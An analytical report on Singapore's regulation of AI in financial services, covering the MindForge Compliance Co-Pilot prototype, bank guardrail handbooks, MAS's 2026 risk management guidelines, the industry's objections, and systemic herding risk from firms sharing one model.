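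The consortium tested its framework on one working prototype, the Compliance Co-Pilot, which answers questions about financial regulation. UOB, Accenture, Standard Chartered, HSBC, Citi and Microsoft built it. They gave it anti-money-laundering policies from Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the United States, along with credit risk policies from Singapore and Malaysia.

The prototype uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from documents it has just looked up. The developers split the policies into short passages and stored them in a searchable database. When a compliance officer asks how MAS's rules on customer checks have changed, a search model finds the passages that best match the question. OpenAI's GPT model then uses them to write an answer, with citations that the officer can check.

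Compliance experts from several banks tested the prototype over several rounds. They rated 76% of its answers to nearly 200 questions "accurate" or "accurate but incomplete", which leaves almost 50 that were neither. The consortium did not say how many of the 76% were incomplete. This matters in compliance because an answer that correctly gives four of the five conditions for opening an account could still lead a bank to break the law.

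With about 200 questions, chance alone could move the 76% result by roughly six percentage points either way. The developers reached it after several rounds of refinement and did not say whether the final questions were new. If they had tuned the prototype on the same questions, it would probably do worse on new ones. The prototype also dates from the time of GPT-4, so its score is little evidence of what current models can do.

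The experts also tested whether the prototype was more accurate, less biased and less prone to hallucinate than GPT-4 on its own. The consortium gave no score for GPT-4, so the size of any improvement is unknown. It also published no figures for bias, hallucination or time saved. It rated the risk of bias as moderate after safeguards, but left the Veritas checklist's fairness questions unanswered because it found too little research on how to assess fairness in generative AI. The prototype used only public documents, so it was an easy test of security.

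The consortium relied mostly on judgement to rate each risk as high, moderate or low, before and after safeguards, according to how likely and how severe the harm was. The risk of hallucination fell from high to moderate because the model answered from retrieved documents. Only the lack of third-party accountability and the unclear origin of the training data stayed high after safeguards. Both risks came from using another company's model, so better engineering at the bank would not have removed them.

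### The banking association's guardrails

The white paper was better at listing risks than at explaining how banks should handle them, and the consortium itself called for more detailed advice. The Association of Banks in Singapore had started work on such advice in January 2024, with ten banks, Accenture and support from MAS. The result was the association's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025). Its cover is dated May 2025, but Rajah & Tann Asia dates its publication to 24 March 2026.

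The working group sorted more than thirty of its members' uses of generative AI into seven categories: coding, transcription, translation, summarising documents, creating content, searching for knowledge and improving processes. A bank looks up the category that fits its use, finds the usual risks and chooses from nine types of guardrail. It can then find suggestions for specific controls in an accompanying spreadsheet. For the loan letter, the bank might write tighter instructions for the model and use a tool to check the output.

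The handbook is more practical than the white paper, but it leaves out the hardest problem. A bank could follow it closely and still not know what to demand from its supplier. The group identified fourteen common risks and covered ten. It sensibly passed the other four, including third-party accountability and data leaks, to other committees of the association because they fell outside its expertise in data management.

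### Phase two and AI agents

Phase two of MindForge directly addressed the supplier problem and extended beyond banking and generative AI. Rajah & Tann Asia lists 24 financial institutions (twelve banks, eight insurers and four capital market firms) as participants, along with trade associations and technology companies. Wong had hoped in 2023 that insurers would join, and they did, but only after the first phase had produced its framework.

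The plan for phase two was to produce a governance handbook and an updated Veritas toolkit, according to GFTN's *MindForge*, an account of the session that launched the phase. The consortium published a handbook for executives first, in November 2025. Its 17 considerations range from the board's responsibilities to staff training, and two deal specifically with third-party AI, according to Linklaters.

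MAS announced the complete AI Risk Management Toolkit on 20 March 2026 (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). The toolkit consists mainly of a detailed operational handbook and case studies from financial institutions, and its structure follows the guidelines MAS had already proposed. The announcement doesn't mention new Veritas software, so it is unclear whether banks got a better way to measure the fairness of generative AI.

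The operational handbook keeps the bank accountable for AI "irrespective of whether it was built or procured", as quoted by Fintech News Singapore. It acknowledges that suppliers tend to refuse requests for details of their training data, often for commercial reasons, and sets out what a bank can do then:

- **Test the product.** The bank runs it through many scenarios before buying, to learn from its behaviour what the supplier won't disclose.
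- **Bring in an outsider.** An auditor or similar body inspects the supplier's controls and reports to the bank without revealing the details.
- **Ask for an indemnity.** The supplier promises to cover certain losses, such as the cost of a copyright claim. This gives it a reason to be careful, but doesn't prevent the harm.

The handbook also includes the AI Card, a standard form on which suppliers describe a model's intended use, limits and training data. This should especially help smaller firms, because suppliers may find it harder to refuse a request that many customers make in the same words.

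Banks need to keep testing models after buying them, because suppliers keep changing them. Suppose the bank tries the letter-writing model on 500 past refusals and finds 10 wrong explanations, or 2%. Six months later the supplier updates the model, and the same test would find 40, or 8%. At 1,000 refusals a month, misleading letters would rise from 20 to 80. The bank would find out only if it repeated the test, if the supplier told it about the change, or if customers complained. The handbook therefore recommends continued monitoring, and Fintech News Singapore suggests contract clauses that require suppliers to give notice of important changes.

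These measures improve on the 2024 paper, which mostly told banks to ask for more information. They make the bank less dependent on what a supplier discloses, but the bank still can't see inside the model. An indemnity also compensates only the bank, so the applicant who spent a year fixing the wrong problem gets nothing from it.

The toolkit also covers AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. An agent handling the loan application might collect the documents, refuse the loan, write the letter and close the file. If it misread the applicant's income at the first step, the error would carry through to the rest. Comparing the letter with the recorded reason would not reveal the error, because both would be based on it. The bank would have to compare the agent's record with the original documents, or have a person do so before the file closes. When MAS released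 the toolkit, it said it would set up a new industry group to develop ways of managing the risks of agents, among other tasks.

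## Whether voluntary guidance is enough

When Wong left MAS in May 2024, its AI principles were still voluntary. MAS has since gone into much more detail, but it still relies on guidance. The European Union has passed binding law for some of the same uses of AI. A financial trade body, however, has objected that parts of MAS's guidance are too demanding.

### The case for guidance

In 2023 Wong relied on technology-neutral rules and on principles that MAS had worked out with the industry. The main argument for this approach is that nobody knew which uses of AI would matter. A law written then with chatbots in mind could easily have missed the AI agents that firms are now starting to use.

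Even guidance has lagged behind the technology. MAS acknowledged AI agents in the guidelines it drafted in November 2025, but ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's capital markets, thought the draft still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning. It also objected to a passage that named types of computer chip. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents. A statute would probably become outdated faster, because it takes longer to amend.

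Firms can also adapt limits they already have. Menon, the former managing director of MAS, asked in November 2026 why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (quoted in Tan Nai Lun, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Copying a manager's limits is a good start but may not be enough. If a manager needs approval for any trade above S$100,000 and makes ten trades a day, she can move at most S$1 million a day without approval. An agent with the same limit could make 500 trades in an hour and move S$50 million, so the firm would also have to cap the total value of its trades.

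### What a binding law adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, or if it assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Fines for large companies that break these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

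The best argument for such a law is that it gives customers a right they can enforce themselves. Under the EU Act, a rejected loan applicant would have a legal right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, and she could use it even if the supervisor had never looked at the bank's model. FEAT also calls for explanations, but she could not enforce it.

The Act also places duties on suppliers, whereas FEAT addresses only financial firms. This gives banks only limited help, because a bank that turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring system takes on the provider's duties. The model's maker has separate obligations, but the bank must still show that the finished system is fit for lending.

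Wong's worry about outdated rules applies less to a law organised by use, because banks will still be deciding who gets a loan when today's models are obsolete. The EU's timetable gives him more support. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as credit scoring to December 2027 at the latest. On that schedule they would start two months after the first part of MAS's new guidelines, so binding law would not have protected borrowers any sooner.

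### Whether the principles changed what banks did

The FEAT principles are not legally binding, although Wong used the word "require" to describe them in parliament. The best evidence of whether banks followed them anyway is a review of selected banks that MAS carried out in mid-2024, just after Wong left. MAS published the results that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024).

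The banks already made significant use of older AI. They used it to detect suspicious transactions, estimate how many borrowers would repay early and forecast cash withdrawals from ATMs. Generative AI was at an early stage, and banks mainly used it to help staff rather than to deal with customers directly. MAS described how common several ways of managing the risks were:

| Practice | How common among the banks |
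|---|---|
| Updated roles, policies and processes to deal with AI risks | Most |
| A central statement on responsible use of AI | Most |
| A formal inventory of where the bank uses AI | Most |
| A forum that brings together departments such as risk, legal and technology | "A number of" banks |
| Principles mapped to specific controls, and controls to the departments responsible | "Some" |

The last row is the most important for judging FEAT. A control might stop a bank from launching an unfair loan model, for example by requiring the data team to compare approval rates between groups and a named department to accept the result before launch. A statement that the bank will use AI fairly would not stop the launch. More than five years after MAS published its principles, most of these banks had a statement, but only some had such controls.

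It is also unclear how much of the progress was due to FEAT. Regulators in Hong Kong and the Netherlands published similar principles in 2019, and banks have their own reasons to avoid a scandal. MAS conducted the review to collect good practices for the rest of the industry to copy, not as an audit, so the results provide little information about the weakest banks and almost none about small insurers or fund managers.

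FEAT probably did more to get banks to write policies than to change how they built and tested their models. The reaction to MAS's draft guidelines of 2025 is further evidence of this. The guidelines built on the review, yet Linklaters expected them to require "major compliance uplift exercises". Firms that had already turned the principles into working controls should have had less to do. Law firms earn money from compliance work, so Linklaters had some reason to predict a lot of it, but ASIFMA also predicted a heavy burden.

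### The guidelines of 2026

MAS proposed the guidelines for all financial institutions on 13 November 2025, in a release republished by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Under the draft, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms with material exposure would set up a committee drawn from several departments. Each firm would identify the AI it used, keep an inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relied on it.

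The ratings would determine how strict the controls had to be, so a firm would check a model that refuses loans much more thoroughly than one that sorts internal emails. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists controls on data, fairness, explanations, human oversight, suppliers, testing, monitoring and changes to the system.

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026 and gave firms more time to comply than the twelve months it first proposed. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capabilities from 7 October 2028. This order makes sense for firms, which can't control AI they haven't found. But the draft put fairness and explanations, the parts most likely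 to help customers, among the life-cycle controls, so customers have to wait longest for them.

A firm that ignores an MAS guideline commits no offence and faces no civil penalty. But MAS can take this into account when assessing the firm's risk, and a poor assessment can bring closer supervision. Many people in the field treat the guidelines as close to obligatory. Digital Policy Alert calls them "requirements", and Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* said the draft contained controls that firms "must adopt". Wong was legally wrong to say "require", but the word was closer to how a large bank probably reads its supervisor's expectations.

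The guidelines extend Wong's approach more than they reverse it. FEAT remains in place, and firms can still tailor the guidelines to their own risks. Wong's successor as chairman, Gan Kim Yong, has also called MAS's approach principles-based, according to Fintech News Singapore. FEAT mostly described how AI should treat customers. The main change is that a supervisor can now ask a firm for its AI inventory, risk ratings and test results, which makes it harder for the firm to rely on a statement of good intentions.

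The guidelines still fall short of the safety threshold Wong called for at the Milken Institute, because each firm has to judge what level of safety is reasonable for its own uses.

### The industry's objections

ASIFMA supported the overall framework in its response of 30 January 2026. Its main complaint was duplication. Banks already rate their suppliers under MAS's outsourcing rules, mostly by how much damage a failure would do. The draft added an AI rating, so a bank could have two ratings and two sets of paperwork for the same supplier. ASIFMA wanted firms to use their existing processes, including committees and inventories run from a regional or global head office.

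ASIFMA's objection to extra committees is fair, but it is weaker for supplier ratings if a bank's existing process mainly covers outages. An AI service can give wrong answers while running normally. A claims model that misreads one clause but stays online all year would still score well in a report on outages. Banks could add questions about wrong answers to the existing review, which would address much of ASIFMA's concern while keeping the check.

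ASIFMA also objected to using complexity as a main measure of risk. It argued that a simple model can seriously harm clients while a complicated internal tool does very little harm. It is right about how much harm an error causes, but complexity also affects how hard the error is to find, so it is still worth recording. ASIFMA proposed basing the rating on impact and reliance, with complexity as a secondary factor that could adjust it, which seems reasonable. MAS had not invented the complexity measure, which its 2024 review had already listed, alongside impact and reliance, among the key dimensions for rating AI risk at banks.

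The larger dispute was over suppliers. Most of ASIFMA's members wanted the guidelines to cover AI that a firm buys, but not AI that a supplier uses in providing some other service. Otherwise, they said, the guidelines would reach a huge number of ordinary contracts. Two invented cases show why it is hard to draw the line there:

- A bank hires a caterer that uses AI to plan its deliveries. If the system fails, lunch is late. Making the bank assess that system would be a waste of time.
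- A bank hires a debt collector that uses AI to decide which borrowers to call and how often. The bank never bought the AI, but a bad model could harass people who are ill or have already paid.

ASIFMA's proposed limit would leave out both cases. But ASIFMA also argued that risk depends on how a firm uses AI and whom it affects, and by that test the debt collector belongs in scope. MAS seems to have kept the wider scope, since CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. MAS also tells firms to apply the guidelines in proportion to risk, so the bank should be able to ignore the caterer.

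ASIFMA made a stronger point when it said suppliers should answer for the parts of a system that only they can change. It cited the EU AI Act as one place where lawmakers had explored a similar division of responsibility. Although ASIFMA had warned MAS against prescriptive rules, it was pointing to a binding law as a model, at least for suppliers. MAS can't easily copy that part of the Act through guidance to banks, because it doesn't supervise most AI suppliers.

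ASIFMA wanted MAS to be more specific on some subjects. It asked which personal attributes count as "protected" in Singapore, how far fairness testing should go, what firms must tell customers about AI and what a proper channel for complaints looks like. PwC had complained in 2018 that MAS offered little guidance on appeals, and the industry was still asking for much the same thing more than seven years later. Flexible principles are cheaper for firms when they leave room for judgement, but less so when every firm has to pay lawyers to guess what MAS would accept.

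### When many firms share a model

Guidance and binding law both work mainly by getting each firm or supplier to control its own systems. This approach is poorly suited to the herding risk that Wong called "low" in August 2023. For example, suppose ten trading firms each use a model that makes a serious mistake on 1% of days. The table shows the average results over a year of 250 trading days if the firms' mistakes are independent, and if all ten use the same model and make the same mistakes.

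| | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, added up across the ten firms | 25 | 25 |
| Days on which at least one firm errs | 24 | 2.5 |
| Days on which at least two firms err | About 1 | 2.5 |
| Days on which all ten firms err | Practically none | 2.5 |

The chance that all ten firms' models fail on the same day is one in a hundred if the firms share a model, compared with one in 100 billion billion (0.01 to the tenth power) if their models are independent. The shared model gives the market more days without a failure, but when it fails, every firm may sell at once, leaving fewer buyers to steady the price. Even if only half of each firm's mistakes came from a shared fault, all ten would fail together on at least one day a year on average.

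No firm could detect the difference by testing its own model, because the error rate is 1% in both cases. Even if every firm followed the guidelines perfectly, the market would still be exposed. The EU Act wouldn't solve this either, since its list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading.

The example exaggerates the danger in some ways. Firms that build on the same foundation model may give it different data, instructions and risk limits, so they won't always make the same trades. Ten small firms could also sell together without moving a large market. But models can herd even without making a mistake, if they all react at once to the same bad news.

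Wong based his judgement on limited adoption, and the 2024 review partly supports him. Banks were using generative AI to assist people, not to act for them. They also used older AI to spot abnormal market movements, which is different from trading on them. Several used popular methods based on decision trees, such as XGBoost. Using the same method is less risky than using the same finished model, because each bank can train its model on its own data.

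His reason has become weaker since then. Firms in Singapore are starting to let agents handle claims and credit applications, and by November 2026 Menon was warning banks and wealth managers about agents' freedom over clients' money. Neither fact shows how much trading AI now decides, which is needed to update Wong's rating. Still calling the risk low simply because it was low in 2023 would be a mistake.

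International regulators take the problem seriously but admit they can't measure it well. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board listed correlated market behaviour and dependence on a few AI suppliers among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked comparable data. In July 2026 MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce on cyber and technology risks from the most advanced AI models, as Benicia Tan reported. The taskforce doesn't measure herding, but it deals with another shared weakness, since attackers could use one flaw against many banks.

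The inventories in MAS's guidelines could help it see how many trading desks depend on the same model. If firms record which supplier's model they use and for what, MAS could combine the records. This is a reason to be careful with ASIFMA's request that firms record only minimal details of low-risk uses. Ten firms might each treat a news summariser as a minor convenience for their traders, but if all ten bought the same product and it misread a central bank's announcement, they could all sell on the same false news. According to ASIFMA, the draft guidelines excluded simple summaries of research from some expectations, and it was unclear whether firms had to list them in the inventory at all.

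MAS would also need to plan for what happens after someone finds the fault. The draft mentioned "kill switches" for turning off an AI system, and ASIFMA replied that it may not be feasible to shut down every design immediately. It suggested alternatives such as slowing the system down or disabling only part of it. A complete shutdown is often the safest choice for a single firm, but if ten firms that normally buy and sell a share all switch off the same model in the same minute, trading in that share could largely stop. Only a regulator that knew the firms used the same model could prepare for this.
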